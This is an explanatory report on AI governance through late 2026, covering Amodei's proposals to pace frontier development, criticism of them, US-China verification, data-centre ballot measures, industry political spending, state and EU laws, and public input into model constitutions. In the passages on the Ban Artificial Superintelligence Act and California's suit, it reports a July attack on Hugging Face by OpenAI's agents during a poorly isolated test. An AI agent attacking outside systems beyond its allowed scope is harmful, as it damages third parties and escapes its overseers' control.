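Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced companies must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work to prevent harm can keep up. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

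Amodei (2026) rejects determinism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that people once imagined building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", but he thinks the size of the risk depends on choices. He would require frontier developers to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He would let the government block training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He opposes a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes that people can build it safely.

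Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, which would give people time to study the model. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

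The AI Futures Project modelled what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and models could keep finding better methods to use when training resumed. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

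The waiting periods slow progress more because they restrict the use of AI in research. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay the automation of research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but their order suggests that a delay gains little time if it doesn't restrict the fastest-growing part of the process.

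Better security could still be worth more than two or three days, because a thief who stole the model would not follow any of Anthropic's precautions. The delay also shows that a leading company can slow down without collapsing, which counts against the strongest determinist claims, though it does not show that a company could do so for years.

#### Criticism of the proposals

Sacks, the Trump adviser, said in September that developers are responsible for making AI safe and that fear of it was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also asked the companies why they need the government's permission if they want to slow down, as the conservative site Townhall reported in Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. After the November essay, he called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they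 are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down, and Anthropic did so. But in the racing model, a leader can use only its lead for safety, so a company might want a rule that binds its rivals too. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most a few months apart and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months. A law that slowed every American developer would let them use their lead over China for safety, rather than their much smaller leads over each other. The worry about capture remains reasonable, because the companies know far more than any regulator and will try to influence the law's details.

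In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but denies that the industry can restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring to banking supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposals would partly address this objection by letting the government block a model, but it does not yet have that power.

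Amodei believes that safe practices spread because other companies copy what attracts talented staff, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to the top on safety also races towards superintelligence and encourages others to do both. The safety gains don't justify the race towards superintelligence if even the best company's safety standard is inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks it is.

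Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time people need to make superintelligence safe. Amodei seems to think that careful work in the United States can make the risk very small, whereas Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence reliably. If Lifland is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months over China is not nearly enough, however well American companies cooperate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Research would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition allowed. Amodei would answer that a pause might give authoritarian states the lead. Their dispute depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows, and on whether China would accept an agreement that both sides could verify.

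### Could the United States and China check an agreement?

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to regularly discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from both sides, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

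That month Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Such a promise is very hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and an engineer could turn one into the other with a software update.

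A limit on training large models would be easier to check, because training needs thousands of chips working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips and checking their use as separate problems. Inspectors could look for data centres by tracking electricity use, cooling equipment and chip purchases. They would then need evidence that the chips they knew about were not training a forbidden model.

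*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of evidence, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several independent checks. Some layers rely on the chips, which could keep signed records of their work. Others use separate equipment, such as sensors that measure power or devices that monitor traffic between machines. Chips usually exchange far more data during training than when answering customers, so heavy traffic could suggest that training is under way. Inspectors could also rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Human sources may matter more than they seem to, since a defector exposed the Soviet weapons programme.

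One technical method is to repeat a sample of the work. A data centre would record what it had computed, and inspectors would run randomly chosen pieces again on machines they trusted. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 pieces would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.99^300). Inspectors could therefore catch substantial cheating by repeating only a small part of the work. The inspections would need safeguards to stop inspectors from stealing trade secrets or military information, and neither country would readily let the other install equipment in its data centres.

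The method does not cover chips that a country has not declared. A hidden data centre would be the AI equivalent of a secret weapons laboratory, though it would need far more electricity, as well as equipment that few companies can make. Better training methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, so a hidden site that was too small one year might be large enough a few years later. METR's finding suggests this change is speeding up. Lifland's preferred policy, a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish small research experiments from ordinary business use.

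Inspectors can deter cheating without making it impossible if they can find a secret project early enough for the other side to respond before it produces a decisive advantage. If such a project took two years to produce that advantage, an inspection system that could find it in six months would probably deter it. If faster AI research cut the two years to three months, the same system would find the project too late.

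## What have voters and laws changed so far?

American voters have made it harder to build data centres in dozens of communities, but they have not stopped anyone from training a more capable model. No country has prohibited superintelligence, and the main laws that now apply to frontier developers, in California and the European Union, mostly require them to assess risks, publish information and report serious incidents.

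### How opinion becomes policy

Politicians have more reason to follow public opinion when voters are paying attention to an issue, because they may lose votes by ignoring it. They have even more reason if a rival party takes the popular side. When few voters are paying attention, companies and campaign groups have more influence, since they follow bills in detail and can offer politicians money or expertise.

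For most of 2026, neither American party was widely seen as better on AI, and voters who saw no difference between them could not choose an AI policy by choosing a party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey from February and March, found that 65% of adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But when respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Donald Trump, 24% said "about the same", the largest such share for any of the eight issues in the survey.

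Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary people's opinions affect policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle and high incomes, recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Middle-income opinion predicted policy when considered alone, but its separate effect fell to almost nothing once they accounted for high-income opinion and interest groups.

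Critics replied that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same thing, so it is hard to tell whose views the government follows. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Gilens had earlier found a much larger advantage for the affluent where support differed by at least ten percentage points, so the dispute is partly about which disagreements to count.

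Gilens and Page also found a result that may matter more for AI. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. A committee, a minority of senators or a president can block an American bill, so popular proposals often fail. The 43% figure is an average over very different issues, but it suggests that large majorities in polls are a poor guide to what Congress will do about AI.

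### Data centres and the midterm elections

Data centres drew voters' attention to AI in a way that fear of superintelligence had not. In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and took the restrictive side in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned all data centres.

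These votes are the clearest case of public pressure changing what companies can do, because where the measures were binding, voters made the rule themselves. Developers of large sites must now build elsewhere. The largest AI data centres need about a gigawatt, forty times the 25-megawatt limit. But a town's ban applies only within its borders, and some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory.

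Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Their reasons had little to do with machines taking control. In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat since 1986 to win the post of agriculture commissioner, after hearing from ranchers across the state that data centres threatened their water. If a data centre used little water and its owner paid for its power supply, many of these voters would be satisfied, but a company could still use it to train a dangerous model.

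In the 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres, often while campaigning on the cost of living. In Texas, the incoming senator James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the state's next governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

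The number of votes the issue changed is harder to estimate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) used exit polls and found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted Republican. A month earlier, 84% of registered voters had told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

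Edwards (2026) notes in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that a Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose. This is only a correlation. If most of those lawmakers were Republicans, many would have lost in such a strongly Democratic year whatever they thought about data centres. The midterms are good evidence that opposing data centres is politically safe and popular, but weaker evidence that supporting them causes lawmakers to lose their seats.

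### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and investors financed two opposing networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

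Their biggest fight was in June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's law on frontier AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally.

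The networks then largely avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's affiliates made one large exception, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

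*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. However, crypto groups provided about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent. Most Republicans backed by either AI network also lost, including those Public First backed. The results are therefore better evidence of how voters viewed the parties than of how they viewed AI regulation.

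Money can still buy influence without deciding an election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto committees spread small sums among candidates who are sure to win, partly to reward their loyalty. White argues that much of the committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November defeats have weakened it. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, and it still has about $20 million.

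### What developers must now do

Voters have had much less direct influence on laws about the models themselves. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What a frontier developer must now do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Prepare for similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
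| Federal override of state AI laws | Not passed | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | Nothing |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | Nothing, unless a court or settlement requires it |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document its models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks |
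| Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposed in November 2026 | Nothing |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting | Nothing |

#### California

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also tell the state about risks from using their models internally, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

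Several developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California passed SB 53. The law mainly adds legal consequences for companies that abandon their published frameworks. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California also cannot use the law to stop a company from training or releasing a model that the company's own framework permits.

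Public concern probably helped keep AI regulation before California's legislature, while the industry had more influence on what the resulting law required. In 2024 the legislature approved SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Supporters cited polls showing that Californians wanted it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, though he said he objected because it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which left out those requirements and had Anthropic's support. Public opinion had hardly changed between the two bills, so it doesn't explain by itself why the second became law.

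#### New York

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final text drops that prohibition and closely follows California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office to oversee these developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

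Bores's defeat did not affect the law, but it may affect other politicians. State legislators considering a similar bill now know that it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. They have also seen both leading candidates in a closely watched race campaign on AI safety.

### Why Congress has not acted

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill failed later that year. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

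The public opposed these attempts. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a November 2025 poll in its collection *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*. In that poll, 57% opposed using the defence bill to block state laws and 19% supported it. The Senate's vote also had other causes. State attorneys general and governors of both parties wanted to protect their own powers, and some senators were defending state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. Public opinion made the vote easier, but it is impossible to say whether it decided the result.

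In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of frontier developers every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety advocates would have gained from the audits, which went further than anything in SB 53, but the draft would also have kept states from going further still.

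By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Lawmakers were also more willing to regulate, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the only action that seemed plausible before the elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on AI's electricity costs. Voters also complained most directly about electricity, so even this weak response followed what was most visible to voters rather than the size of the possible danger.

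The new Congress meets in January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to proceed, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has strongly supported building data centres. Supporters of tougher rules will therefore need Republican votes, and they have some chance of winning them because AI divides the parties less than other issues do.

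### The petition against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. More than 100,000 people signed within a few weeks.

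No frontier developer stopped work because of the petition, and no government adopted the prohibition it called for. The petition gave signatories no way to pressure companies, and it did not explain how a government could recognise a system that was about to become superintelligent. But it showed that people who agree on little else could support a ban, which made the idea harder to dismiss as partisan.

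Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. The petition may have helped lead to the bill, but the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is at least as likely a reason for it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building superintelligence.

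The bill has to define superintelligence by traits that inspectors could find before anyone has built it. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. A definition that covers only systems far beyond human ability might take effect too late, while a broader one could ban useful products. Casar now prioritises a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would target an activity rather than a level of ability, but a regulator would still have to decide how much AI help a human research team could use.

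### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can restrain a company under existing law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has no new duty unless it settles or loses. If it loses, other developers will have to consider that they could be liable for what their agents do to outsiders during a badly isolated test.

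An advantage of lawsuits over SB 53 is that a judge can examine what a company did, not only whether it followed its own plan. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and compensation and court orders would be of little use after a permanent loss of control. The threat of a suit might still lead companies to take more care beforehand.

The attack is enough to explain the suit, because California would have had grounds to investigate it even if nobody had ever polled the public about AI. The state's attorney general is elected, though, and so has reason to notice that the public is angry about AI.

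### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Outside China, the European Union's AI Act places the most demanding legal duties on frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who releases a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

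Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning at Anthropic's recent rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which California's law does not allow the state to do. Both powers apply only to models on the European market, so a developer that trained a dangerous system and used it only internally, outside Europe, could escape them.

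The duties for general-purpose models followed a surge of public attention. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no specific rules for such models. Members of the European Parliament developed detailed ones in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology widely known. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups, and the final law was a compromise. The timing suggests that ChatGPT changed politicians' priorities, but they had used it themselves and could have acted without pressure from voters.

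Companies kept pressing for changes, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain and the United Nations have so far produced plans for international rules but have not imposed any duties. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. This order may delay binding rules for developers in Britain, because a domestic law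 could take effect before the G20 governments agree on anything.

On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to the newsletter The Science Diplomat.

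Campaigners have demanded a treaty on these weapons since 2013 and have helped keep the subject on the agenda, but 13 years of discussion produced only an agreement to draft a text. Most governments at the conference could not make the countries with the most advanced weapons accept limits, and the conference normally decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

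Sacks's charge that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit has a respectable precedent in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A large company can afford lawyers and safety staff, while a small one may not be able to. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

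Privacy law provides some evidence that rules can favour large firms even when lawmakers mean to restrain them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15% in the short term. The market for these suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

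Supporters of SB 53 reply that it exempts smaller companies from its main duties. At the $500 million threshold, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue, which is a burden, but a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The leading developers also evidently disagree about which laws would benefit them, which counts against a simple story of regulatory capture. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic supported stricter rules.

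The objection is stronger against licensing, under which nobody can train or release a powerful model without permission. Established companies would know the regulators and could lobby for tests that suited their methods. The objection also applies to a federal override of state laws, which Leading the Future wants. A single national rule would be simpler, but companies would need to influence only one legislature. Governments can reduce the danger by using independent auditors, publishing their tests and barring officials from moving straight into industry jobs, though none of these is foolproof.

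### Do they cede ground to rivals?

Another objection, that strict rules in one country let competitors elsewhere get ahead, is weak against disclosure laws. Writing a safety framework does not delay a training run by much, and foreign companies that sell a frontier model in the EU must follow the same rules as local ones. China also regulates its developers.

A ban on superintelligence in one country would be different, because it would remove a major competitor without affecting the others. Supporters could repeat Grace's point that nobody gains by being first to build something lethal, and add that a country that has stopped is better placed to ask others to stop. But if the danger is small, the country would give up a great advantage, and if it is large, people would still be exposed to what other countries built.

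Data-centre bans may shift AI development abroad without making it safer. They limit where companies can build, but place no conditions on what companies train. If enough American communities adopted them, developers might put more of their compute in countries with cheap power and fewer independent journalists, courts and regulators. A state could instead make permits conditional on requirements such as outside inspection of what companies train in the data centre. November's ballot measures concerned electricity, water and land, and did not include that option.

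## What happens when the public is asked to help set AI's direction?

Since 2023, AI companies and a few governments have invited members of the public to help decide how AI should behave. Participants have agreed on many points, and the organisers have adopted some of their ideas. But in the best-known exercises, no frontier developer promised in advance to follow the result. The companies mostly asked how a chatbot should answer questions, and did not let participants decide whether or how fast to build more capable AI.

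### Methods of public participation

The simplest method is to survey people and use the results to help write a model's rules. Researchers may show participants several answers to the same request and ask which is best. The developer's staff then decide whether to change the rules. Participants usually answer alone and learn little about the subject.

Polis, an open-source online platform, lets participants help write the questions. Anyone can post a short statement, and others vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants cannot reply to one another, which gives them little chance to quarrel. Software compares the votes and groups people who tend to vote alike, so organisers can see which statements divide the groups and which all the groups support.

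The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject. Organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then answer the original survey questions again. The main result is the change in their answers. Participants do not write proposals together, which Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers much more complex and difficult.

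The organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite thousands of people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members meet over several weekends, hear experts and campaigners, draft recommendations and vote on them. This method gives people the most time to think, but it is expensive and usually involves only 50 to 150 people.

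#### How much power participants have

Even a well-run discussion may have no effect if the organiser is free to ignore it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a "Democracy Levels" framework, which sets milestones for organisations that want to make decisions about AI more democratic. At the lowest level, an organisation decides everything itself. It moves up by handing more of the decision to a democratic process.

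An organiser that holds a consultation only has to listen. One that promises to respond must also explain which recommendations it rejects and why. If the public's decision is binding, the organiser has to carry it out even if it disagrees.

The influence of a citizens' assembly depends on how the government responds, as two European cases show. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The recommendation was not binding, but parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

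### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic ran the most fully documented attempt to let the public write a model's rules, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input on technology. In a method called Constitutional AI, Anthropic gives a model a list of principles, called a constitution. An AI grader compares two possible responses to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes the model more likely to respond that way. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its model Claude, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

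#### Gathering the statements

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers could not balance it by race with the company's tools. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because many people in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This made the exercise workable, but it excluded people who do not follow news about AI but may still be affected by it.

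Participants were told that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. They started with 21 example statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They had to cast up to 30 votes before they could add their own statements. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. The removed statement was about who may use AI, while the organisers wanted rules about how a chatbot should respond, so their view of relevance limited what participants could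 decide.

#### Turning votes into principles

Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The groups disagreed, for example, about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723.

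Suppose 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement. About 82% of all participants would support it, but it would score only about 0.5 and not get into the constitution. Either opinion group could therefore block a statement that the other liked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. However, the method protects only the groups that the software detects. If wheelchair users were spread across both groups, the other members could still outvote them.

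The researchers set the threshold at 0.723 so that the highest-scoring public statements would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They matched the number because they did not know whether the training would work with a much longer document. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

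The public's version had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what a model should avoid.

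#### How the models differed

Anthropic trained two small models that were identical except that one used a public constitution and the other used the standard one. They were almost equally capable: the public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, especially disability. Anthropic called the overall difference in bias clear but small.

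People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, which means people would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the gap as only just statistically significant.

When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model refused more often on questions from political opinion surveys. Both behaviors fit the participants' emphasis on objectivity, since many political questions, unlike the moon landing, are not a matter of evidence.

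The tests are good evidence that a model can follow rules from the public without becoming less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same practice requests. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests.

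#### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic took one new principle from the exercise for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the ones the company had published in May 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. About half of the public's concepts had no counterpart in Anthropic's constitution, so the company evidently left out most of what was new.

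In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document meant to teach Claude to exercise judgement, as *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports. Anthropic describes the new document, *Claude's Constitution*, as a statement of its own intentions for Claude and "the final authority" on its vision for the model. The public had helped write an experimental constitution, but Anthropic kept the right to decide what went into the one it adopted for Claude.

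### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project a few months earlier, in June 2023. About 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe, and they could add other concerns. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience" for the results. OpenAI responded to them in an open report, according to a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government. This went a little further than an ordinary consultation, though responding to people's priorities did not require OpenAI to adopt them.

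OpenAI also gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic methods for deciding AI's rules. The teams built tools such as video discussions and chatbots that helped people work out their values. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team had American participants write policies on subjects including vaccine information, and that every policy got more than 72% support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

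The teams also found problems. Public views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single exercise may soon be out of date. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor access to technology. In every session one team ran, a small group felt strongly that AI should not refuse to answer certain questions, and they rejected the rules the majority voted for.

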